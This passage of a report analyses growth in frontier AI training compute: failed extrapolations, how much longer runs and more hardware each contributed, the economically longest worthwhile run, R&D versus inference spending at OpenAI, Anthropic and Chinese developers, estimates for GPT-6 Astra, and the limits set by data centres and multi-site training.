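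The trend stopped almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a post from an online forum, found that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, it would have doubled more than ten times, growing about 1,500-fold. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, slightly less than twice the 1,860 that Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero.

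This pause occurred because AlphaGo Zero had used unusually large amounts of compute for its time, which also made a trend line drawn through it much too steep. Language models then took several years to reach the compute of game-playing systems. Their training compute could therefore grow 5× a year from 2020 even though the largest run of any kind hardly grew from 2018 to 2021. A shortage of chips was not the cause, since GPT-3 took about 0.03% of the yearly capacity of NVIDIA's chips alone, by the estimate above.

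### The CSET forecast of 2022

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, extended OpenAI's trend line into the 2020s and asked what would stop the trend from continuing. They named three obstacles: the cost of training, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of making so many chips work together.

The cost estimates use the rental prices of Google's chips. On the trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days of computing, at a cost of over $450 million. By May 2023 the cost of the largest model would match the $13.25 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would match the entire GDP of the United States. Cheaper computing would delay this only slightly. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost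 would pass GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027.

Lohn and Musser's calculation for chips is similar to the one in this report. They estimated that 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year and lasted three years, which makes 105 million in use. They assumed that each chip performed 163 trillion operations per second in practice. Running all of them for three years would yield about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and on the trend line, training a single model would require that much by December 2025. If their estimate of supply was too low by a factor of ten, they added, the date would move only to December 2026.

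The paper's estimate of chip supply was in fact wrong by more than that, and in the other direction. The paper assumed that data centres received 37% of NVIDIA's chips, or 28 million a year, because they brought in 37% of its revenue. Data centre chips cost far more than gaming chips, as the paper acknowledged, so the true number had to be lower. Epoch AI's sales figures for 2022 contain about 770,000 of NVIDIA's main AI chips, roughly 36 times fewer than the estimate. At the trend line's growth rate, dividing the supply by 36 brings the limit forward by only a year and a half.

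The third obstacle was communication between chips. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, ran on 4,480 chips. It was too large for one chip, so its developers split each copy across 280 chips and trained several copies in parallel on different data. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and beyond some number they spend too much time waiting. Lohn and Musser considered this arguably the main barrier to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread the work over many more chips.

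They were right in their central forecast that the 3.4-month doubling would end within two or three years at the latest. They suspected that it already had, since GPT-3's training compute was well below the 20,000 petaFLOPS-days that the trend implied for its release date. By the end of 2025, the trend implied a training run about 3,000 times larger than Grok 4's, which would have needed every AI chip sold by then for about seven years.

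But the obstacles held back training less than the paper suggests. Training compute kept growing about 5× a year. Lohn and Musser had calculated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take 450,000 petaFLOPS-days to train, and the real GPT-4 took roughly half that. Engineers also found ways to coordinate far more chips. Grok 4's training would have occupied about 190,000 H100s if it ran for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI reports that developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster.

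Most of the difference comes from the growth rate. Starting from GPT-3's actual training compute and growing 5× a year, a model would have reached 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in early 2030 instead of December 2025. The early forecasts were right that exponential growth in training would run into a limit, but they were based on a trend that had already ended. The present argument uses a slower trend supported by more data, but the date it predicts also depends heavily on whether the recent growth rate continues.

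### Do better algorithms escape the limit?

One objection is that the number of chips may not matter much if developers keep learning to do more with less computation. Lohn and Musser cite the example of AlexNet, whose performance a developer could match in 2018 with only 1/25 as many operations as in 2012.

Better algorithms improve the results from each FLOP, but they do not raise the number of FLOP that a chip can perform at its peak, so they do not change the limit on training compute. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes up the same chips for the same time whether its algorithm is good or bad. "Mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have more parameters for a given number of operations, but those operations still have to run on existing chips.

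The objection is stronger against a different claim, that AI progress must slow when training compute does. Algorithms could in principle make up the difference, but they would have to improve faster than they do now, because today's progress already includes their present rate of improvement. Suppose growth in training compute slows from 5× to 2.5× a year. To keep the product of compute and efficiency growing at its old rate, the yearly growth factor for efficiency would have to double. In the AlexNet example, that means going from about 1.7× a year to 3.4×. Lohn and Musser thought faster algorithmic improvement was unlikely to make up fully for the lost growth in compute, though they noted that efficiency has at times improved almost as fast as compute in some fields.

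Better algorithms can also change how much computing developers want. They might make a smaller run good enough, as with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and needed only a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's chips. Developers would then choose to slow the growth of training compute before the supply of chips forced them to. Or better algorithms might make each FLOP so valuable that companies order many more chips. That would relax the limit, but only as far as manufacturers could make the stock grow faster.

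## How much of the growth came from longer runs, and when does that end?

A developer can raise training compute without extra chips by running training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. The estimate covers 38 models.

The increase was far from steady, as the training times that Epoch AI lists for some of the largest models show:

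| Model | Published | Training time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 38 days | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
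| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Training time rose sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then stayed at about three months for two years. Some runs took much longer. Falcon-180B, from 2023, trained for 180 days, and OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019, trained for 296 days, but both used far less compute than GPT-4. The list has no training time for any frontier model after Grok-3, so runs may have started to lengthen again.

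### Splitting growth into time and hardware

Dividing a run's training compute by its length gives its working speed, which is the combined peak speed of its chips times their utilisation.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Growth in training compute | 68× | 17× |
| Growth in training time | 6.3× | 0.95× |
| Growth in working speed | 11× | 18× |
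| Growth in working speed, per year | 2.3× | 4.4× |

The Grok-3 estimate here is lower than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the previous section. Using the higher figure would change the last entry to 5.1×.

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware used for the largest training runs grew about as fast as the world's stock of chips, and the rest of the growth in training compute came from longer runs. After GPT-4, all the growth had to come from hardware. At 35% utilisation, training GPT-3 occupied about 0.8% of NVIDIA's installed chips and training GPT-4 about 1.0%, but training Grok-3 occupied 3.3% to 4.3%, depending on the estimate of its training compute. The increase after GPT-4 is large, although three models are a small sample.

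Epoch AI's often-quoted statement that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute comes from the decomposition described earlier, which starts in 2018. In that analysis, training time grew 1.53× a year, chip speed 1.41× and the number of chips 1.69×, so training time accounts for 33% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. For the years since 2020, growth of 1.4× in training time would account for only 21% of the 4.8× growth in training compute.

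### Did the hardware grow 2.4× or 3.2× a year?

Without the increase in training time, the remaining growth comes from hardware. Epoch AI gives two figures for this hardware growth in a draft analysis on a preview site. It estimates that the computing power used for frontier runs grew about 2.4× a year, almost the same as the 2.3× for NVIDIA's stock. But it also calculates how much compute each model would have used if its chips had run for exactly one year, and this grew 3.2× a year. Since every run in that calculation has the same length, 3.2× should also be the growth rate of the hardware.

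The 2.4× figure matches the product of the trends in chip speed and number of chips since 2018 (1.41 × 1.69). Those trends draw on partly different sets of models and measure only peak speed. The 3.2× figure starts in 2020 and includes any gains in utilisation. It comes from just 19 models, and its 90% interval of 2.3× to 4.3× includes 2.4×.

For frontier runs since 2020, 3.2× fits better than 2.4×. Multiplied by the 1.4× growth in training time, 3.2× gives 4.5× a year, close to the measured 4.8×, while 2.4× gives only 3.4×. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation has risen by roughly 1.1× a year, which closes only a small part of the gap between 3.4× and 4.8×.

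Estimates of growth for whole computing systems differ. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5× a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates 3.55× a year by comparing the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for one site in Texas in 2026.

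The choice of hardware growth rate affects how much of the growth gap longer runs explain. If the hardware grew only 2.4× a year, longer runs explain nearly all of the gap, because the hardware share barely rose. If it grew 3.2× or a little more, a twofold gap is the product of about 1.4× from longer runs and 1.4× from a larger hardware share and better utilisation combined.

### The longest run worth doing

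Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, but the run is partly stuck with those it started with. Beyond some length, a developer would therefore get a better model by waiting and then training for less time. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that length in *The longest training run* (2022).

In the simplest version, a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and buys all its chips when the run starts. The speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before the deadline, when a dollar buys only e^(−*gL*) times as much speed as it will at the deadline. The chips then work for *L* years, so

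**work done per dollar ∝ L × e^(−gL)**

Making the run slightly longer raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1 ÷ *L* per added year and lowers the second at a proportional rate of *g*. The two effects cancel when 1 ÷ *L* = *g*, so the best length is *L* = 1 ÷ *g*.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated *g* for chips at 0.281, or about 1.32× a year, which gives a run of 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, and their rate adds to that of the chips. A growing budget can be a third. The results depend heavily on which of these the calculation includes:

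| What improves while the developer waits | Chips added during the run? | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

In 2025, Epoch AI repeated the calculation for chips and algorithms with newer growth rates. It assumed that a dollar buys 1.35× as much computing speed each year, and that algorithms need a third as much compute each year for the same result. Then *g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, and *L* = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

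The limit is a soft one. Suppose that two developers have the same budget and want to finish at the end of December. One starts in January and the other in July. By July, the chips and algorithms together are about twice as good, which almost exactly makes up for having half the time. Counting each FLOP as worth more when a better algorithm uses it, runs of different lengths compare as follows:

| Length of run | Result, relative to the best length |
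|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A one-year run therefore sacrifices very little, while a two-year run wastes more than half of what the money could have achieved.

The rate of algorithmic progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval for it is 2× to 6× a year, which alone moves the best run length from 12 months to under 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates between about 3× and 4×, which give 7 to 9 months. A slowdown to 1.5× a year would by itself make longer runs worthwhile, raising the best length to 17 months.

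### When runs reach the limit

If Epoch AI's trend continues, frontier training runs will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The draft analysis uses a limit of one year, which runs would reach in March 2029. Its summary gives an interval of 2026 to 2036 for that date, but its detailed results give February 2028 to November 2030. With a limit of three years, the date moves to 2031.

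The higher limit accounts for only about half of the 22 months between May 2027 and March 2029, because training time that grows 1.4× a year takes one year to go from 8.6 months to 12. The rest comes from differences in the fitted trends.

Both dates assume that training times are still rising along the fitted line. That line implies about four months for early 2025, but Grok-3 trained for 90 days. If training times grew 1.4× a year from that point, they would reach 8.6 months in April 2028 and a full year in April 2029. If they have stayed flat since GPT-4, longer runs stopped contributing to growth in 2023, well before the economic limit.

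It is easier to estimate how much longer runs can get than when they will reach their limit. A 90-day run could become 2.9 times longer before reaching 8.6 months, or 4.1 times longer before reaching a year. If the annual growth factor of training compute were twice that of the chip stock, longer runs would make up the difference for 1.5 to 2 years.

### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

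Past training runs do not fit the reasoning behind the limit. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested that reasoning on 95 runs. The chips used were on average 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved computing speed per dollar. If developers had been weighing longer runs against waiting for better hardware, longer runs should also have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs from the same year, but there was no such pattern. Researchers in the online community of EleutherAI, which builds open models, said they did not plan runs this way.

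Two of the calculation's assumptions are also doubtful. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better hardware. And a developer that buys chips shortly before its deadline can use them for the next run, whereas the calculation assumes that most of their value is wasted. The ability to reuse chips favours shorter runs with more chips.

These problems weaken the reasoning more than the limit itself. If the developer already owns its chips and gains nothing from newer ones, only better algorithms give it a reason to wait, and the best run length is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or 11 months. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which exceeds only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months. Jaime Sevilla, replying to the post, said that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.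 He still expected a limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace.

Even when a developer can add chips during a run, growing budgets are a reason to start later if the algorithm is fixed at the start, because the added chips would run an ageing algorithm. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its 2025 update because money that arrives later can still buy chips for the same run, which seems to remove one reason for waiting. The 10.2-month case, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, shows that budgets still matter when the algorithm is fixed. With the 2025 growth rates for chips and algorithms and the original rate for budgets, the same formula gives only about 6.6 months.

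However, developers may not have to commit to one algorithm for a whole run. Commenters on the forum version of *The longest training run* noted that developers regularly save a model's state during training and can resume from it, even with an improved training method. A developer can also release a model after three months, then train it for another three and release an update. This could push total training time past the limit, as long as the model's basic design is still worth building on.

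Competition pushes developers toward shorter runs. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot hold its best chips for a year without a result. An early mistake also wastes more computing time in a long run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long pre-training run. These pressures may explain why frontier runs stayed near three months when the economics would have allowed longer ones.

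### Keeping up 5× a year without longer runs

Once training runs stop getting longer, the hardware used for each frontier run has to grow 5× a year to keep training compute on its trend. If the chip stock grows 2.5× a year and utilisation stays constant, the share of the stock used for each run must double every year. While runs were getting longer, that share only had to grow about 1.4× a year.

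If Grok 4 trained for 90 days at 35% utilisation, it used about 1.5% of the world's AI chips in mid-2025. If the largest run's share doubled every year from there, it would be 12% in mid-2028 and 48% in mid-2030. If the share grew only 1.4× a year, it would be about 8% in mid-2030, but training compute would grow 3.5× a year instead of 5×.

Individual data centres are not growing fast enough to supply the extra hardware. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024. Developers would have to make up the difference by using more of each site or by combining several. Adding chips is also an imperfect substitute for running longer, because more chips have to exchange more data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that this exchange would substantially reduce utilisation for runs about 100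 times larger than those at the time of publication.

But a developer may be able to take chips from its other work instead of waiting for new data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in September 2025 that the leading companies could sustain 5× growth for another one to two years by devoting a larger share of their computing power to training.

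## How much of a developer's computing can one run take?

To make a training run larger without making it longer, a developer has to use more chips. A developer's world share is the fraction of the world's compute stock that it uses. A run's hardware share is that world share multiplied by the fraction of the developer's chips that the run occupies. If a developer uses 8% of the world's chips and gives a quarter of them to one run, the run's hardware share is 2%. To raise its world share, a developer has to outbid other buyers for new chips, but it can give a run more of the chips it already has whenever it is willing to take them from other work.

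### Where the computing goes

Developers split their computing between inference, which serves users, and R&D compute, which covers all the computing used to make models. The final training run is only the last step of R&D. Before it, developers run smaller experiments, produce synthetic data (training text that another model writes), and train models they never release.

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for R&D compute, meaning training plus research, $5 billion.

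The reports did not separate final runs from other training, so Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. Smaller models, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora, bring the total to about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending. This share does not change much under other assumptions about research costs, falling to 7% if they are spread over four years and rising to 12% if only the $1 billion is counted.

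Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later. They converted training compute into dollars by assuming 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and the same chip prices as for OpenAI.

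| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | – |

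MiniMax's share is high largely because of its video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments used to develop them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers only the computing it rents.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs, because they can copy what the leaders have learned and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle whether Denain and Wu were right, but they are enough to show that OpenAI's 10% was not an anomaly.

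The split between R&D and inference varies more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving nearly three quarters to R&D in 2024. Anthropic shifted toward R&D. The table's 2025 figures for Anthropic are Epoch AI's reading of press reports and total $6.8 billion. That is close to the $7.33 billion for all computing and infrastructure that Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* later reported from the company's prospectus. Using the same filing, Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

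### A year's spending and the chips in use

All these percentages are shares of a year's spending, so they don't show what fraction of a developer's chips a run uses while it lasts. A developer could use 10% of its yearly R&D compute by giving one run all of its R&D chips for five weeks, or a fifth of them for six months.

The two measures differ widely for GPT-4.5. The run cost $390 million, about 6% of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If that number grew at a constant rate, OpenAI had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when the run was probably under way. A run on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have occupied between a fifth and a half of them, with a middle estimate of about a third.

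Final runs' share of spending also understates their share of the arithmetic. Experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait to start the next job, whereas engineers work hard to keep the chips in a final run busy. If experiments reach half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that account for 10% of the spending perform 18% of the FLOP.

### What a larger run displaces

Suppose that a developer splits its computing evenly between users and R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, and that final runs take a tenth of the R&D half. Out of every 100 hours of chip time, 50 go to users, 45 to experiments and other research, and 5 to final runs. Doubling the final runs takes only 5 hours from the other research. Raising them fivefold takes 20 hours, or nearly half of it. Raising them tenfold takes all 45, and the developer would have to turn users away to raise them any further.

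Developers use experiments to find out which methods are worth using in a big run, so cutting experiments makes the run itself less valuable. Grok 4 may be an example. It is the largest run with a public estimate, but evaluators did not find the model markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, co-author of the 2022 CSET forecast, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result".

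Moving chips from serving customers to training reduces revenue. Anthropic brought in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of that computing. The average overstates what the company would lose by moving a few chips, because it could drop the least profitable work first. But its filing also states that customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware, so any chip it moves to training could have earned revenue. OpenAI has faced the same choice. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the company as "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to concentrate on fewer products, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The products OpenAI cancelled included Sora.

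A larger run also puts more of a developer's computing at risk. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI could withstand the setback because the run had used about 6% of its computing budget for the year. If a failed run had used half of the budget, the company could have lost its place among the leading developers.

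You applied this reasoning to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that the run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's computing served users, which left the equivalent of 280,000 chips for all its R&D. The run would have taken at least 70% of those. You told Transformer that tying up so many chips "would be pretty irresponsible".

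### How much should go to training?

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* suggests that developers should not let either training or inference use far more computing than the other. Its economic argument starts from the fact that a developer can reach the same quality in different ways. It can train a better model, or use a weaker one and spend more computing on each answer, for instance by letting the model reason at length or by generating many answers and picking the best. A developer can also train a small model on more data than usual, which takes more computing at first but less for each later answer.

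As a rule of thumb, using ten times as much compute for training cuts the inference compute needed for the same quality by a factor of ten. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could therefore use 10 for each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

The general rule follows from comparing small changes. Let *T* be the computing spent on training and *I* the computing spent on inference, and suppose that 1% more training saves *α*% of inference at the same quality. The extra training costs 1% of *T* and saves *α*% of *I*. As long as the saving is larger, the developer should train more, so the cheapest split is where the two are equal:

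**T = α × I, so training's share of the total = α ÷ (1 + α)**

Training gets half of the computing when *α* = 1, two thirds when *α* = 2, and one third when *α* = 0.5. Training and inference would differ by more than a factor of ten only if *α* were above 10 or below 0.1, and Epoch AI found no evidence for such extreme values.

The rule has limits because the methods for trading training against inference eventually stop working, and developers must decide on a run before they know how many people will use the model. Epoch AI has also found that inference over a model's lifetime often uses far more computing than its training, which would not happen if developers followed the rule closely.

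The rule also leaves out experiments, which makes it hard to apply to real budgets. In 2024, OpenAI spent 2.8 times as much on R&D compute as on inference, but only about 0.3 times as much on final runs as on inference. Both ratios are within a factor of ten of equal spending, so we can't use the rule to tell whether OpenAI's final runs were too small. It does give a reason not to put nearly all compute into one run, because well before that point a developer could match the resulting model more cheaply with a smaller one that did more computing per answer.

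### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

In 2025, OpenAI chose to make its final training run smaller. Each numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training.

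Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to improve models with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks with automatic tests, and training makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques allowed a developer to cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the old post-training.

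Developers put more compute into reinforcement learning because it used so little to begin with. If it makes up 1% of a run's training compute, tripling it raises the total by only 2%, while tripling pre-training roughly triples the total. Epoch AI estimates that tripling reinforcement learning was at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But a larger model takes longer to work through each practice problem and needs more computing for each experiment. The developer also needs many high-quality problems, which take time to design. OpenAI was short of time, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result in August 2025.

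OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computing than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. Other developers made similar choices. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs were growing 5× a year. Until then, the best model had usually come from the largest run.

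Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary, because reinforcement learning could not keep using so little computing. By one estimate, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training computing would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would add as much computing as tripling pre-training. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, so a large run would take a smaller share of its total computing. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training computing than GPT-4.5 and that runs would return to their earlier growth, "though perhaps not for long". It acknowledged that a shortage of good training data or practice problems might prevent this.

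### What is known about GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips at the company's Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. This supports Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the FLOP count and Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

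We can still make a rough estimate. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Huang identifies the chips as NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell generation, each of which is worth about 2.5 H100e. Together they are worth about 250,000 H100e, which matches what Epoch AI estimates for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from December 2025 to March 2026. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was training there "right now".

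Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the run lasted or what utilisation it reached. In 16-bit arithmetic, the possibilities look like this:

| Length | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 days | 35% | 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 180 days | 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could as much as double these figures. Heavy use of reinforcement learning would lower them, because chip utilisation is lower while a model generates its practice answers.

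The middle estimate of Astra's training compute is about three times what the same method gives for GPT-4.5. If training compute had grown 5× a year, it would have increased about elevenfold between the two releases. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, which is five times the middle estimate and twice the highest one. Astra is therefore OpenAI's largest run, but it probably did not bring training compute back to the old trend. Another developer may have done a larger run, and a six-month run using 8-bit arithmetic would have come close to the trend.

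Astra also seems to have taken a smaller fraction of OpenAI's chips than GPT-4.5 did. Its 250,000 H100e were 14% of the roughly 1.74 million OpenAI used at the end of 2025, while GPT-4.5 took about a third of OpenAI's chips. These fractions are rough, but OpenAI's total computing grew so fast that Astra could use about four times as much hardware as GPT-4.5 and still displace less of OpenAI's other work.

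### The largest data centres

Even a developer willing to give half its chips to one run may not have them all in one place, where they can exchange data most easily. The size of its largest data centre therefore limits the run, unless the developer can spread the run across several sites.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site doubles about every seven months, and at the end of 2024 it was 100,000 H100e, at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. A year later it was 470,000, at a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. That campus had 2.3% of the world's 20 million H100e, up from the largest site's 1.4% share a year earlier. By May 2026, Meta's Prometheus had reached 760,000.

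Newer chips explain part of this growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the electrical power of the largest site doubles every ten months. Its computing power doubles faster because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt.

At 35% utilisation for 90 days, Prometheus as it stood in May 2026 could have performed a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the size of Grok 4's. The capacity of single sites therefore did not keep runs below that size in 2026, at least for a developer with a whole site to itself. Few developers have one to themselves. Colossus 2, for example, which Epoch AI lists as the largest site in November 2026, also serves Anthropic and the programming company Cursor.

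The limit becomes tighter later if runs return to the trend. Meta plans to have about 3.7 million H100e at its Hyperion site by January 2028, the largest figure in Epoch AI's projections up to that date. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, and a 90-day run of that size would need about 10 million H100e. Hyperion would need more than eight months for the same run, which is close to the economic limit on run length.

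### Training across several sites

A developer can get around the limit on a single site by giving each site its own copy of the model. Each copy trains on different data, and at regular intervals the sites exchange the corrections they have calculated, average them and continue from the same parameters. How well this works depends on how long each exchange takes compared with the work between exchanges.

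For example, a model with one trillion parameters has 16 trillion bits of corrections to send if each correction is stored in 16 bits. A connection that carries 10 trillion bits per second would take 1.6 seconds to send them. If the sites calculate for 20 seconds between exchanges, waiting for the transfer makes the run 8% longer, though engineers can avoid some of that wait by sending the first corrections before the last are ready. A connection ten times slower would make the run 80% longer. Connecting distant sites is therefore mostly a matter of paying for enough cable capacity, although the waiting still lowers the chips' utilisation.

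Google already did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. The size of OpenAI's site is further evidence. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. That data centre held only about 58,000 H100e in January 2025, so a run in the upper half of the range would not have fitted there.

Some companies have built sites that would suit such runs. In May 2026, Google had about 440,000 H100e in four data centres around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, and in nearby Council Bluffs, Iowa. That was more than it had at any single site that Epoch AI lists. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, serve OpenAI, and Epoch AI expected them to reach a combined 1.2 million H100e by June.

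Reinforcement learning makes distance between chips less of a problem. Much of the work is generating practice answers, which chips in different cities can do separately. They only need to send back the answers and occasionally receive new parameters. If post-training continues to take up a growing share of each run, the size of the largest single site will limit runs less than it did when nearly all training compute went to pre-training.

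### One to two more years of 5× growth

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers' total computing would grow more slowly because larger projects take longer to complete. A developer may have to wait for new data centres, power plants or even chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year between planning and use. It estimated that developers could still sustain 5× growth in their training runs for one to two more years by giving training a larger share of their computing.

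Epoch AI did not publish the calculation behind "one to two years", but the formula for the time left under a ceiling gives a similar answer. The run's fraction of the developer's chips has to grow by 5 divided by the growth factor of the developer's total computing. If half is the most that a developer would give to one run, since the rest must serve users and support experiments, the time left is:

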